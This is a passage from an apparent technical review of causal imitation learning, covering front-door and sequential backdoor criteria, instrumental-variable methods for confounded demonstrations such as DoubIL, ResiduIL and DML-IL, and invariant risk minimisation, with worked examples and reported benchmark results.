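U_X and U_Y are each 1 with probability 0.9, and U_W is 1 with probability 0.1. Substituting gives Y = U_X ⊕ U_W for the expert, so

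P(Y = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the imitator always chooses X = 0, then Y = U_W ⊕ U_Y, which is also 1 with probability 0.82. If it always chooses X = 1, that probability is 0.18. The imitator can compute both probabilities with the front-door formula, which shows that always choosing X = 0 will match the expert.

This policy is not a copy of the expert, who chooses 0 only 82% of the time. Copying that frequency would earn 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.70. If U_X is 1 with probability 0.7 instead, the expert's figure falls to 0.66, and choosing 0 three quarters of the time matches it. (The paper's footnote changes U_W instead, but its answer of 0.75 only works for U_X.)

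All this needs a record of Y, which an imitator normally lacks. A recorded variable S can stand in for Y if the action affects Y only through S. The imitator then looks for a policy that reproduces the expert's distribution of S. If X and S are both binary, the solution is

π(X = 1) = [P(S = 1) − P(S = 1 | do(X = 0))] / [P(S = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(S = 1 | do(X = 0))]

(The printed version swaps the two actions.) The solution must lie between 0 and 1, so the expert's P(S = 1) must lie between the values the two fixed actions produce. In the coin-flip models above, both actions give ½ and the expert gets 1, so there is no solution.

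Zhang and colleagues tested this using an image of a handwritten 0 or 1 as W. The L1 distance between their method's reward distribution and the expert's was 0.063, compared with 0.190 for a policy that copied P(x).

### Several actions in a row

So far the imitator has acted only once. With several actions, checking each one separately isn't enough, because the imitator's earlier actions change what its later actions respond to. Kumor and colleagues show this with two coins, U₁ and U₂. The expert's first action is X₁ = U₁. A recorded variable Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂ then appears, the second action is X₂ = Z, and the reward is

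Y = ¬(X₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ U₂)

The expert always earns 1, because each coin appears twice in the brackets. The imitator has to guess X₁ without seeing U₁. Seeing Z afterwards doesn't help, because Z is independent of U₂, so the imitator earns 0.5 whatever it does.

An older version of the backdoor criterion for sequences of actions accepts this problem because, when it checks X₁, it deletes the arrows into X₂, as if someone would set X₂ from outside. But the imitator will choose X₂ by looking at Z, which leaves the path X₁ ← U₁ → Z → X₂ → Y open.

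The sequential π-backdoor criterion corrects this. For each action, it replaces the arrows into all later actions with arrows from the inputs that the imitator will use for them. In this modified graph, the action must meet one of two conditions:

- its own inputs block every path to Y that remains after deleting the arrows out of the action, or
- it has no effect on Y, direct or indirect.

The second condition covers mistakes that later actions can make harmless. Suppose X₁ matters only because the expert looks at its result before choosing X₂. If the imitator can base X₂ on another suitable variable, a wrong guess at X₁ no longer affects the reward.

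Kumor and colleagues prove that this criterion, too, is necessary and sufficient. Their algorithm, FindOx, finds suitable inputs in polynomial time whenever any exist.

They also cloned experts in 10,000 random models for each of four graphs. On a graph where a later action had to compensate for an earlier one, the average gap from the expert's mean reward was 0.04% with the new criterion and 0.26% with all observed variables as inputs. On the graph of the two-coin example, where no guarantee is possible, the average gap was only 0.19% when cloning from all observed variables. The drop from 1 to 0.5 is therefore a worst case. "Not imitable" means that nobody can guarantee a match from the graph, though the clone may still do well.

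### Doing better than the expert

Cloning can at best match the expert, but inverse reinforcement learning can sometimes do better. It first learns a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy to maximise that reward (*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

*Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the true reward is X ⊕ Z and the expert chooses X at random, earning 0.5. The engineer knows only that the reward has the form αx + βz − γxz, with α positive and smaller than γ. That is enough to show that the best policy sets X to 1 when Z is 0 and to 0 when Z is 1, which earns 1.

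Hidden confounding breaks the ordinary method. In a second example, the driver hears a horn that the drone does not record and earns 1, while inverse reinforcement learning produces a policy that earns 0.5. Ruan and colleagues therefore restate the problem as

min over π, max over M, of E_M[Y] − E_M[Y | do(π)]

where M ranges over all the models that fit both the graph and the recording. The inner step finds the model in which the imitator falls furthest behind the expert, and the outer step chooses the policy that makes this worst gap as small as possible. If the result is 0, the policy is at least as good as the expert in every model. If it is negative, the policy is better in every model.

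Searching over all possible models is impractical. But if the imitator's inputs satisfy the sequential π-backdoor criterion and none of them can be left out, the gap becomes

Σ r(x, z) (ρ(x, z) − ρ_π(x, z))

where r is a candidate reward function, and ρ and ρ_π are the frequencies with which the expert and the imitator produce each combination of actions and inputs. Existing algorithms, including adversarial imitation, can already solve this problem. The causal analysis only determines which inputs they should get.

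### Long tasks with hidden wind

Tagor and colleagues apply the same idea to longer tasks, in which a simulated four-legged "ant" robot or a humanoid has to walk through a maze. The ant's expert knows which way the ant is facing. The imitator has a compass instead, and a hidden wind disturbs both the compass and the ant. In the humanoid task, the imitator can't observe the velocity of the humanoid's centre of mass, and hidden tremors disturb a vibration sensor. The compass and the vibration sensor are colliders, so the causal methods leave them out.

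Tagor and colleagues adapt two existing algorithms:

- SQIL gives each step in the expert's recording a reward of 1 and each step of the imitator's own practice a reward of 0, then trains on both by reinforcement learning.
- IQ-Learn estimates the long-run value Q(z, x) of each action, such that the implied reward Q(z, x) − γV(z′) is consistent with the expert's behaviour. Here V(z′) is the value of the next state and γ is a discount on the future.

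Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn change only the inputs to SQIL and IQ-Learn. An exact search for the right inputs took over four hours for a task of 2,000 steps, and the number of inputs grew with each step. The team therefore solves the problem for a short stretch of steps and reuses the answer as a sliding window, which is 10 steps long for the ant and 2 for the humanoid. This is valid if hidden influences reach back no further than the window and the causal structure is the same at every step.

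The table gives success rates in percent. In each pair, the first figure is for the causal version and the second for the ordinary version, which used all the inputs.

| | Ant, medium maze | Ant, large maze | Humanoid, medium maze | Humanoid, large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 77.9 / 0.0 | 39.8 / 0.0 | 10.4 / 5.4 | 8.0 / 5.0 |
| Adversarial imitation | 74.1 / 0.0 | 7.3 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
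| SQIL | 90.7 / 0.0 | 45.0 / 0.0 | 24.7 / 0.1 | 8.0 / 0.0 |
| IQ-Learn | 84.3 / 0.0 | 58.9 / 0.0 | 19.1 / 2.4 | 3.0 / 0.0 |

The expert often fails because the wind and tremors are hidden from it too. Tagor and colleagues report that, averaged over the four mazes, Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn reached 91% and 90% of the expert's success rate, compared with 74% for causal cloning. The easier mazes dominate these averages. In the medium humanoid maze, the two algorithms reached only 73% and 57%. The results from the large humanoid maze are weak evidence because the maze is too hard for the expert and the team ran just 100 episodes there.

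The ordinary versions of adversarial imitation, SQIL and IQ-Learn scored zero only when the wind's distribution differed from the one in the demonstrations. When the distribution was the same, they scored about as well as the causal versions.

In a smaller example from the same paper, a traveller can take a sheltered route, which succeeds three quarters of the time, or an exposed route, which succeeds only if there is no wind. It is windy a quarter of the time during the demonstrations, so the two routes are equally good. The expert takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two thirds of the time. The imitator has only a compass, and wind reverses the compass reading.

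The compass still predicts the expert's choice. The expert takes the sheltered route in 6 of 7 cases when the compass points to it, and the exposed route in 3 of 5 cases when the compass points to that one. The clone with the fewest errors therefore follows the compass.

| Success rate | Windy ¼ of the time | Windy ¾ of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone that follows the compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |
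| Clone that ignores the compass and copies the expert's proportions | 0.750 | 0.583 |

The clone that follows the compass tends to take the exposed route when it is windy. Weighting some demonstrations more than others would not fix this. Tagor and colleagues prove that, for each compass reading, following the compass gives the fewest errors, so it remains the best fit however the readings are weighted.

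Leaving out the compass also discards useful information about direction. When the team reduced the disturbance to 15% strength, ordinary adversarial imitation succeeded in 80.5% of runs in the ant's medium maze, against 76.6% for the causal version. In the large maze, the best ordinary method succeeded in 21.2% of runs and Causal SQIL in 51.8%. At half strength, the success rates of ordinary SQIL and IQ-Learn returned to zero in both mazes.

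Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the ant's orientation breaks the full condition for imitability, so the theorem does not guarantee the causal methods' success here. The results show only that the remaining inputs were good enough in these mazes. Both algorithms also need up to two million steps of practice in the environment.

### Where the causal graph comes from

All these methods need the causal graph in advance. The researchers knew the graph for the mazes because they had built the simulation, but an engineer with real recordings has to get it from somewhere else. Tagor and colleagues note that leaving out an arrow from a confounder to the action can lead to the wrong inputs and a biased policy. They regard learning the graph from data as an important open problem.

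Kumor and colleagues reply that the requirement is fundamental, because an agent dealing with latent variables has to get the extra knowledge from somewhere. The highway example supports them. The graph with an arrow from the tail light to the reward and the graph without it can produce exactly the same footage, since the footage includes neither L nor Y. Imitation is possible under only one of these graphs, and no analysis of the footage can determine which graph is correct.

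So the engineer has to know which variables the reward depends on, though not the reward itself. The graph only has to show that tail lights matter to good driving, which is easier to specify than how much they matter. Drawing a graph is much harder when the inputs are camera images, because pixels do not correspond to separate causes.

In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also acknowledge that the causal structure may not be available. They use partial identification, which narrows the possible answers without settling on one. Other methods don't need a known causal graph but make stronger assumptions about the data. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning* (2022) belongs to a line of work on inferring the hidden information while the imitator acts. A framework by Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) uses instruments, which are variables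 that shift the imitator's input but are unrelated to the hidden noise.

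## Hidden noise that shapes both states and actions

In the third form of observational confounding, a disturbance that neither the expert nor the imitator observes affects both the recorded states and the recorded actions. For example, a pilot might try to fly a drone in a straight line through a persistent wind. The recording contains the drone's position and actual heading, but not the wind or the heading the pilot intended. A wind that has pushed the drone to the left is probably still blowing, so the recorded heading also points further left than the pilot intended. A cloned policy can therefore learn to turn left whenever the drone is on the left. When the policy flies the drone, the wind still pushes it, so the drone drifts further off course than it did under the pilot.

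Swamy and colleagues call this temporally correlated noise. Their other examples include a car with sticky brakes, and a seller whose prices reflect raw material costs as well as the chosen profit margin.

The expert has no information here that the imitator lacks, so the imitator can aim to reproduce the expert's intended response to each state. This is E[a | do(s)], the average action if someone put the drone in state s regardless of the wind. Cloning estimates E[a | s], which also depends on how the wind correlates with the state.

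### A linear example

Let z be the part of the drone's position that comes from where it was before, and let u be the wind. The position and the recorded action are

s = z + u

a = θs + u

where θ is the pilot's response to the position. Suppose that z and u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited data, ordinary regression of a on s returns the slope

E[sa] / E[s²] = θ + E[su] / E[s²]

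Here E[su] = E[zu] + E[u²] = 1 and E[s²] = 1 + 1 = 2, so the slope is θ + ½. More data makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to θ. If the pilot corrects half of each deviation, θ is −½ and the clone's slope is 0, so it doesn't correct deviations. If θ is −0.2, the clone's slope is 0.3 and it steers away from the line.

The wrong slope predicts held-out recordings better than the true slope does. With the true slope, the prediction error is u, which has variance 1. With the regression slope, it is u − s/2 = (u − z)/2, which has variance ½. The error is smaller because the position gives information about the wind, which helps to predict the recorded action.

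Now suppose the recording also includes z. Multiplying the equation for a by z and averaging gives

E[za] = θE[zs] + E[zu]

The last term is 0, so E[za] / E[zs] = θ. A variable like z is called an instrument. It must be independent of the hidden noise, affect the action only through the state, and be correlated with the state.

Two-stage regression gives the same answer. The first stage regresses s on z and has slope E[zs] / E[z²] = 1, so the predicted position is ŝ = z. The second stage regresses a on ŝ and has slope E[za] / E[z²] = θ. This works because the predicted position keeps only the variation that comes from z, which is unrelated to the wind.

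An instrument can recover the expert's policy even when the causal graph has no admissible set of inputs. Swamy and colleagues explain that this is possible because they assume, beyond the graph itself, that the noise is added to the action. Without that assumption, one can generally find only upper and lower limits for the expert's response.

### Past states as instruments

A recording of a drone flight doesn't come with a column labelled z, but an earlier state can take its place. In Swamy and colleagues' model, each disturbance affects two successive actions:

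sₜ = T(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

aₜ = π_E(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

where T stands for the dynamics of the environment and π_E for the expert's policy. The disturbance uₜ₋₁ is part of the previous action, which helps determine the present state, and it is also part of the present action. The previous state sₜ₋₁ came about before uₜ₋₁, so the two are independent. It affects sₜ through the dynamics, and it affects aₜ only through sₜ as long as the expert responds only to the present state. It therefore meets all three conditions. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, points out that economists often have to argue at length that an instrument is valid, whereas here the order of events supplies one.

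For policies that need not be linear, the requirement becomes

E[aₜ − π(sₜ) | sₜ₋₁] = 0

for every value of sₜ₋₁. This is a conditional moment restriction: the policy may be wrong about individual actions, but its errors must average to zero whatever the previous state was. In the linear example, it leads back to the ratio E[za] / E[zs].

Swamy and colleagues give two algorithms for finding such a policy. DoubIL is a two-stage procedure that needs a simulator of the environment:

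1. Clone the recorded actions in the usual way. The resulting policy is biased by the noise.
2. Starting from each recorded state sₜ₋₁, run this policy in the simulator for one step to generate new versions of the next state.
3. Train a second policy so that its average output over the generated states matches the recorded action aₜ.

The generated states contain fresh noise, so they don't share uₜ₋₁ with the recorded action.

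The averaging in the last step is essential. In the linear example, regressing the recorded action on individual generated states would return θ/2, because half the variance of those states is new noise that did not affect the recorded action. The paper's outline of DoubIL shows this simpler regression, but its appendix describes a loss that averages over several independent samples before comparing.

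The other algorithm, ResiduIL, needs no simulator. It trains the policy π against an adversary f:

min over π, max over f, of E[2(aₜ − π(sₜ)) f(sₜ₋₁) − f(sₜ₋₁)²]

For any policy, the adversary's best choice of f(sₜ₋₁) is the policy's average error after that state. The expression then equals the mean square of those average errors, which is zero only if the policy satisfies the restriction.

To test both algorithms, the team added noise to the actions of trained experts in three simulated tasks: a lunar lander, the running robot HalfCheetah and a four-legged ant. Part of the noise carried over from each step to the next. Both algorithms came closer to the expert's intended actions than cloning did. With enough data, they nearly matched the expert's reward on HalfCheetah and the ant.

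Comparing the cloned and corrected policies can also reveal hidden noise. With unlimited data, the cloned policy's output in state s differs from the corrected policy's by E[u | s], the average noise in that state. In the linear example this is s/2. A large difference therefore suggests confounding and shows where in the state space it is strongest. But a bad instrument would also make the two policies differ, so the comparison can't confirm that the instrument is valid.

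### When the expert also has private information

A dataset can omit both information that the expert used and noise that nobody saw. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) give the example of an airline's ticket prices in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. The airline's experts set their profit margins based on seasonal demand, which the dataset doesn't record. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the price, but the experts don't know them when they set the margin.

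Write xₜ for what only the expert observes and uₜ for the noise, which has mean 0. The recorded action is

aₜ = π_E(sₜ, xₜ) + uₜ

The imitator can't see xₜ, but past states and actions may contain clues to it. Let hₜ be the whole history up to and including sₜ. The best the imitator can do, in terms of squared error, is the expert's average intended action given that history:

π_h(hₜ) = E[π_E(sₜ, xₜ) | hₜ]

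Cloning from histories doesn't produce this policy, because

E[aₜ | hₜ] = π_h(hₜ) + E[uₜ | hₜ]

and recent history carries traces of the noise, so the last term is generally not zero. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise has a limited horizon: disturbances k or more steps apart are independent. Averaging both sides over everything that could have followed the older history hₜ₋ₖ gives

E[aₜ | hₜ₋ₖ] = E[π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] + E[uₜ | hₜ₋ₖ]

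The older history tells us nothing about the present noise, so the last term is now 0, and

E[aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

This is a conditional moment restriction again, with the older history as the instrument.

DML-IL solves it in two stages. It first trains a roll-out model, which takes hₜ₋ₖ and generates plausible continuations over the next k steps, and then trains the policy on the generated histories. The roll-out model replaces DoubIL's simulator, so the algorithm needs only the recordings. As with DoubIL, the restriction applies to averages over many continuations, not individual pairs of history and action. "DML" stands for double machine learning, a technique for keeping errors in the first stage from distorting the second. One version of DML-IL splits the recordings into several parts and, when training the policy on one part, uses a roll-out model that was not trained on that part.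 Under certain regularity conditions, its estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the sample size.

Shao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the imitator's total expected reward J can fall below the expert's over T steps:

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ T²(cεν + 2δ)

- ε is the amount by which the learned policy π̂ misses the moment restriction.
- ν, the ill-posedness, is the largest factor by which the policy's real error can exceed ε. A weak instrument makes it large.
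- c describes how much a small change in the intended action changes the distribution of noisy actions. For standard normal noise it is ½.
- δ measures how much of the expert's private information the history fails to reveal.

The 2δ term remains even after perfect training. If the expert has no private information, δ is 0 and the bound reduces to the one Swamy and colleagues proved, on the assumption that the imitator later encounters noise with the same distribution. The factor T² makes the bound very loose. In a 500-step task, the length used in the experiments, the bound is not useful unless the expression in brackets is below a few thousandths.

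Those experiments used the ticket example and three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Ant, Half Cheetah and Hopper. Each robot had to follow a changing target speed that the expert could see but the recordings omitted, while noise disturbed both states and actions. With 40 demonstrations, DML-IL earned more reward than the other methods on all three robots. ResiduIL removed much of the effect of the noise but could not infer the target speed. Cloning failed to learn a meaningful policy, with or without the history. The team had rescaled each robot's recorded position by the target speed so that an imitator could work out the speed from the history. The results therefore show that DML-IL can use this kind of information when it is present, but they do not show how often real recordings contain it.

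### Choosing how far back to go

The engineer has to specify the horizon k for DML-IL. If k is longer than necessary, the instrument is still valid but weaker, because the distant past is less informative about the present state.

If the linear example becomes s = γz + u, a small γ makes the instrument weak. The instrument still recovers θ with unlimited data, but with n independent recordings the estimate is typically off by about 1/(γ√n). Lowering γ from 1 to 0.1 raises this error from 0.01 to 0.1 for 10,000 recordings. It also raises the ill-posedness, √(γ² + 1)/γ, from about 1.4 to about 10.

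Shao and colleagues prove that ν never falls as k grows. When they raised the true horizon from 1 to 20, DML-IL's reward declined. At 20 steps it did little better than ResiduIL on ticket prices, because histories that old contained almost no information about current demand. Performance also depends on the solver, and two other algorithms for conditional moment restrictions were only slightly better than cloning at matching the expert's actions on Ant. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025), a longer account of the work, suggests that weak instruments can lead unstable solvers to settle far from the true solution.

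Tagor and colleagues' sliding window for causal adjustment involves a similar choice. In the large ant maze, they got the best results with windows of 1 to 10 steps. Most of their methods did much worse with a window of 100, which gave the policy too many inputs.

If k is too short, the instrument itself contains some of the noise. Suppose that z and u have a correlation of ρ in the modified example. The instrument then returns

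E[za] / E[zs] = θ + ρ / (γ + ρ)

With ρ = 0.05, the estimate is off by about 0.05 if γ is 1 but by 0.33 if γ is 0.1. So a slight violation causes a much larger error when the instrument is weak, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it.

Shao and colleagues measured the effect of setting DML-IL's horizon too short when the noise had a true horizon of 10. Rewards are scaled so that 1 equals the expert's performance without noise and 0 equals a random policy's.

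| Assumed horizon | Half Cheetah | Ticket prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The noise in these tests was a moving average of 10 random draws, so disturbances six steps apart still had a correlation of 0.4. Half Cheetah tolerated this correlation, but the ticket policy had already lost over a third of its reward. This difference would be hard to predict. The standard deviations for Half Cheetah were between 0.1 and 0.3, so only the sharp drop below 6 is clear.

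### Testing an instrument

Swamy and colleagues' algorithms can use an older state as the instrument when the noise lasts longer, but the engineer has to know how far back to go. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, found that both algorithms did significantly worse with the previous state as the instrument when each disturbance affected three successive actions instead of two. In their own model, C2L, a disturbance can affect any number of successive actions. The engineer doesn't need to know the number, because the algorithm looks for a valid instrument among the past states.

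For each candidate instrument, the method finds a function l such that the residual aₜ − l(sₜ) averages to zero at every value of the candidate. It then applies a stronger test, checking whether the residual is fully independent of the candidate. If the candidate is a valid instrument, l is the expert's policy and the residual is pure noise, so the candidate passes. If it is invalid, l is wrong, and the spread or shape of the residual may still depend on the candidate even though its average does not.

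For example, let u and v be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let the candidate be z = u + v, which contains the noise u. For simplicity, let s = z and a = θs + u. The fitted slope is then θ + ½, and the residual is (u − v)/2, which is uncorrelated with z but not independent of it. When z is 2 or −2, the two coins agree and the residual is always 0, but when z is 0 the residual is 1 or −1, so a test of independence detects the dependence.

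If u and v were normally distributed, the test would detect no dependence, because the residual and the candidate would still be uncorrelated, and uncorrelated variables that are jointly normal are independent. Zeng and colleagues prove that in a linear model with normal noise, every candidate passes, valid or not. With suitable non-normal noise, or in nonlinear models that meet a further technical condition, only valid instruments pass, given unlimited data.

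This helps reconcile their result with Shao and colleagues' view that data generally can't establish whether an instrument is valid. The test relies on additional assumptions about the noise and the dynamics, which an engineer can't fully check from the recordings either.

The algorithm starts with the most recent state, works backwards and stops at the first candidate that passes. With few recordings, an independence test can easily miss a real dependence, so the algorithm may stop too early and accept an invalid instrument. In simulations of the lunar lander, HalfCheetah and the ant, accuracy eventually exceeded 80% for every noise distribution Zeng and colleagues tried, and reached about 90% on the two robots. The default noise was normally distributed, but these tasks are nonlinear, so the impossibility result doesn't apply. Policies trained with the selected instruments also beat cloning,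 DoubIL and ResiduIL, especially when there were few demonstrations. The method may do worse if the noise acts differently at different times.

Some hidden influences last for the whole recording and so affect every past state. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) relies on noisy measurements instead. In its example, a driver adjusts to the grip of the road, which the recording shows only indirectly, such as through wheel slip. The method treats this measurement and the previous state as two separate clues to the grip. If both are informative enough, it can compute which action the expert would choose most often if someone set the present state from outside.

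On real intensive-care records with simulated treatment decisions, the method's errors stayed below those of cloning when the patient mix or measurement quality changed. However, the learned policy responds only to the present state, so it can't adapt even when wheel slip shows that the road is slippery.

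## How invariant risk minimisation looks for causes

Most of the remedies so far need a causal graph, a measure of success or a valid instrument, but comparing recordings made under different conditions can sometimes work instead. Suppose an engineer records the same drivers in a second fleet of cars, whose brake lights often fail. In that fleet, an unlit brake light is a much weaker sign that the driver is not braking, but the drivers respond to pedestrians as before. The engineer can compare the two sets of recordings to see which correlation changed and which stayed the same.

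Each recording is an environment, meaning a dataset gathered under one set of conditions. The environments must share the mechanism of interest but differ in other ways. They might come from different countries or successive periods. Most work on this idea concerns prediction in general, with inputs X and a target Y. In imitation learning, Y is the expert's action.

### Why causes give stable predictions

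An intervention on one variable in a structural causal model does not change the functions of the others. So the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any variables except Y, because it depends only on Y's own function and noise. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Economists call the property autonomy, and it is also called modularity.

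Other sets of variables lack this guarantee. The brake light is an effect of braking, so rewiring it can change how the light relates to the driver's braking. Leaving out a direct cause can also make the relationship unstable, since the missing cause may vary between environments.

Haavelmo reasoned from causes to invariance. Bühlmann points out that researchers only recently began to reason from invariance to causes. This is riskier, since a relationship may look stable only because the environments hardly differ. With a single environment, every relationship is trivially invariant. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, cites the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that a generalisation is causal if and only if it is invariant under some appropriate set of interventions. Woodward adds that a claim of invariance is incomplete until we specify the changes under which the relationship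 holds.

### Testing every subset of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the reverse inference into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction. Its linear version assumes that in every environment e

Yᵉ = Xᵉγ + εᵉ

where the coefficients γ are the same everywhere and are non-zero only for the causes of Y. The noise εᵉ is independent of those causes and has the same distribution everywhere. The inputs themselves can have any distribution. The procedure is:

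1. For each subset of the inputs, regress Y on that subset and test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail the test.
3. Return the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

If each test wrongly rejects an invariant subset with probability at most α, the procedure returns only causes with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the true causes form one of the subsets, and if that subset survives, no variable outside it can appear in every surviving subset.

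The engineer doesn't need to know what changed between environments, as long as nothing changed how Y responds to its causes. If too little changed, many subsets survive, and the procedure may return nothing. An empty result is uninformative, but it contains no false cause. Peters and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, the procedure can find all the causes in linear models with normal noise. One sufficient condition is that each input has an environment in which someone intervened on that input alone and moved it away from its usual mean.

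One test of the method used activity measurements for 6,170 yeast genes. One environment held 160 measurements of ordinary yeast, and the other held 1,479 measurements of strains that each lacked one gene. With each gene taken in turn as the target, the method identified eight causal links, and held-out deletions confirmed six of them as strong effects. That hit rate is good, but eight links is very few for so many genes.

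For most of their analysis, Peters and colleagues assume that no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. If one does, regressing Y on its causes no longer returns γ, for the same reason that the hidden wind gave the cloned drone policy the wrong slope. The distribution of Y − Xγ is still the same in every environment, provided the environments do not affect the hidden variable or Y directly. The environment then serves as an instrument. Peters and colleagues outline a version of the procedure that tests this weaker condition and keeps the 1 − α guarantee, but finding γ becomes much harder because ordinary regression can't do it.

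Even without hidden variables, the search is slow, because 30 inputs have about a billion subsets. An engineer can first discard inputs that don't help to predict Y in the pooled data, or assume that Y has only a few causes, but a large search may remain. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-trivial invariant linear predictor exists, even with only two environments and perfect knowledge of their statistics. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer this quickly in every case.

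In images, no fixed subset of the pixels causes the driver to brake, because a pedestrian can appear anywhere. A method for images therefore has to construct the causal features as well as select them, and faster computers would not remove that need.

### An example with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, designed a method for this purpose. They introduce it with an example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

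X₁ = noise with variance v

Y = X₁ + noise with variance v

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

All the noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. There are two training environments, one with v = 10 and one with v = 20.

A model given both inputs has two estimates of Y. The error in X₁ has variance v, and the error in X₂ has variance 1. The best linear combination weights each estimate in proportion to the inverse of its error variance, so X₁ gets a weight of 1/(v + 1) and X₂ gets v/(v + 1).

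| Weight in the best linear rule | v = 10 | v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, used alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂, used alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁, used with X₂ | 0.091 | 0.048 |
| X₂, used with X₁ | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same weight in both environments. It is also the causal rule, since Y is X₁ plus noise. But its mean squared error in training is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, far higher than the 0.91 and 0.95 of the rules that use both inputs.

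Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way to train a model, minimises the average error over the pooled data. A rule that gives X₁ a weight of a and X₂ a weight of b has the error

v[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²

This is linear in v, so pooling two equally large datasets with v = 10 and v = 20 gives the same best rule as one dataset with v = 15. ERM therefore gives X₂ a weight of 15/16, or about 0.94, and X₁ a weight of about 0.06.

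The pooled rule does well as long as conditions stay close to those in training. If v drops to 0.1, its error is 0.88, against 0.1 for the causal rule, because most of the variation in X₂ is then irrelevant noise. Arjovsky and colleagues also consider setting X₂ to one million, in which case the pooled rule predicts about 937,500 for Y, regardless of Y's actual value.

### Why other training methods keep the effect

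Training for the worst case, by minimising the larger of the two training errors, does not protect against such changes in this example and makes things slightly worse. For any rule, the error grows with v, so the larger error is always the one at v = 20. Worst-case training therefore returns the best rule for v = 20, which gives X₂ a weight of 0.952.

One variant subtracts a baseline from each error so that noisy environments don't dominate. If the baseline is the variance of Y, the environment with v = 10 determines the solution, which gives X₂ a weight of 0.909. Arjovsky and colleagues show why such adjustments don't help. They prove that, under mild conditions, the solution of worst-case training is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training errors. In this example, minimising any weighted average is equivalent to training on a single environment with v between 10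 and 20, so the weight on X₂ always lies between 0.909 and 0.952.

Some methods for adapting a model to new domains look for features that have the same distribution in every environment. They would reject X₁, because its variance changes from 10 to 20. Invariant causal prediction also rejects X₁, because it requires both the coefficient and the error variance to be the same in every environment, and here the error variance changes. Every other subset also fails, so the procedure identifies no cause. Bühlmann notes that one could test only the coefficients when the noise level may vary. That test would not reject X₁ here.

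Whether an engineer should give up an accurate but unstable input depends on the changes they expect. Gu and colleagues give an example using photographs of cows, which usually stand on grass, and camels, which usually stand on sand. This pattern holds in 95% of photographs from one environment and 70% from another. An invariant classifier ignores the background. This is the best choice if the pattern might reverse in new photographs, but it loses accuracy wherever the background still matches the animal more than half the time. Ignoring an unstable input is easier to defend for cloned policies, because putting the imitator in control always changes what turns on the brake light.

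### The constrained problem

Instead of choosing a subset of the inputs, Arjovsky and colleagues train a representation Φ, a function that turns the raw input into features. A classifier w then turns the features into a prediction, written w∘Φ. (They use the word "classifier" even when Y is a number.)

The prediction w∘Φ is an invariant predictor if the same w is the best classifier for these features in every environment. With squared error or cross-entropy loss, this holds exactly when the average value of Y, given the features, is the same in every environment. The spread of Y around that average may differ, so X₁ in the example qualifies.

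Invariance alone isn't enough, because a representation that throws away the whole input can also satisfy it. In the example, always predicting 0 is invariant, with errors of 20 and 40. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) therefore looks for the most accurate invariant predictor:

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

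Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. The first line alone is ordinary training, and the second line rules out features whose relationship with Y changes between environments.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) describes invariant risk minimisation as advancing on earlier methods by searching a continuous space of representations instead of selecting subsets of features. The idea can therefore be applied to images, where the causal features are latent. But checking the constraint takes a lot of computation, because one would have to train a separate classifier to completion in every environment for each candidate representation Φ.

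### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

IRMv1 is the practical version. Arjovsky and colleagues derive it in three steps.

**A penalty replaces the constraint.** The training loss becomes

Σₑ [Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λD(w, Φ, e)]

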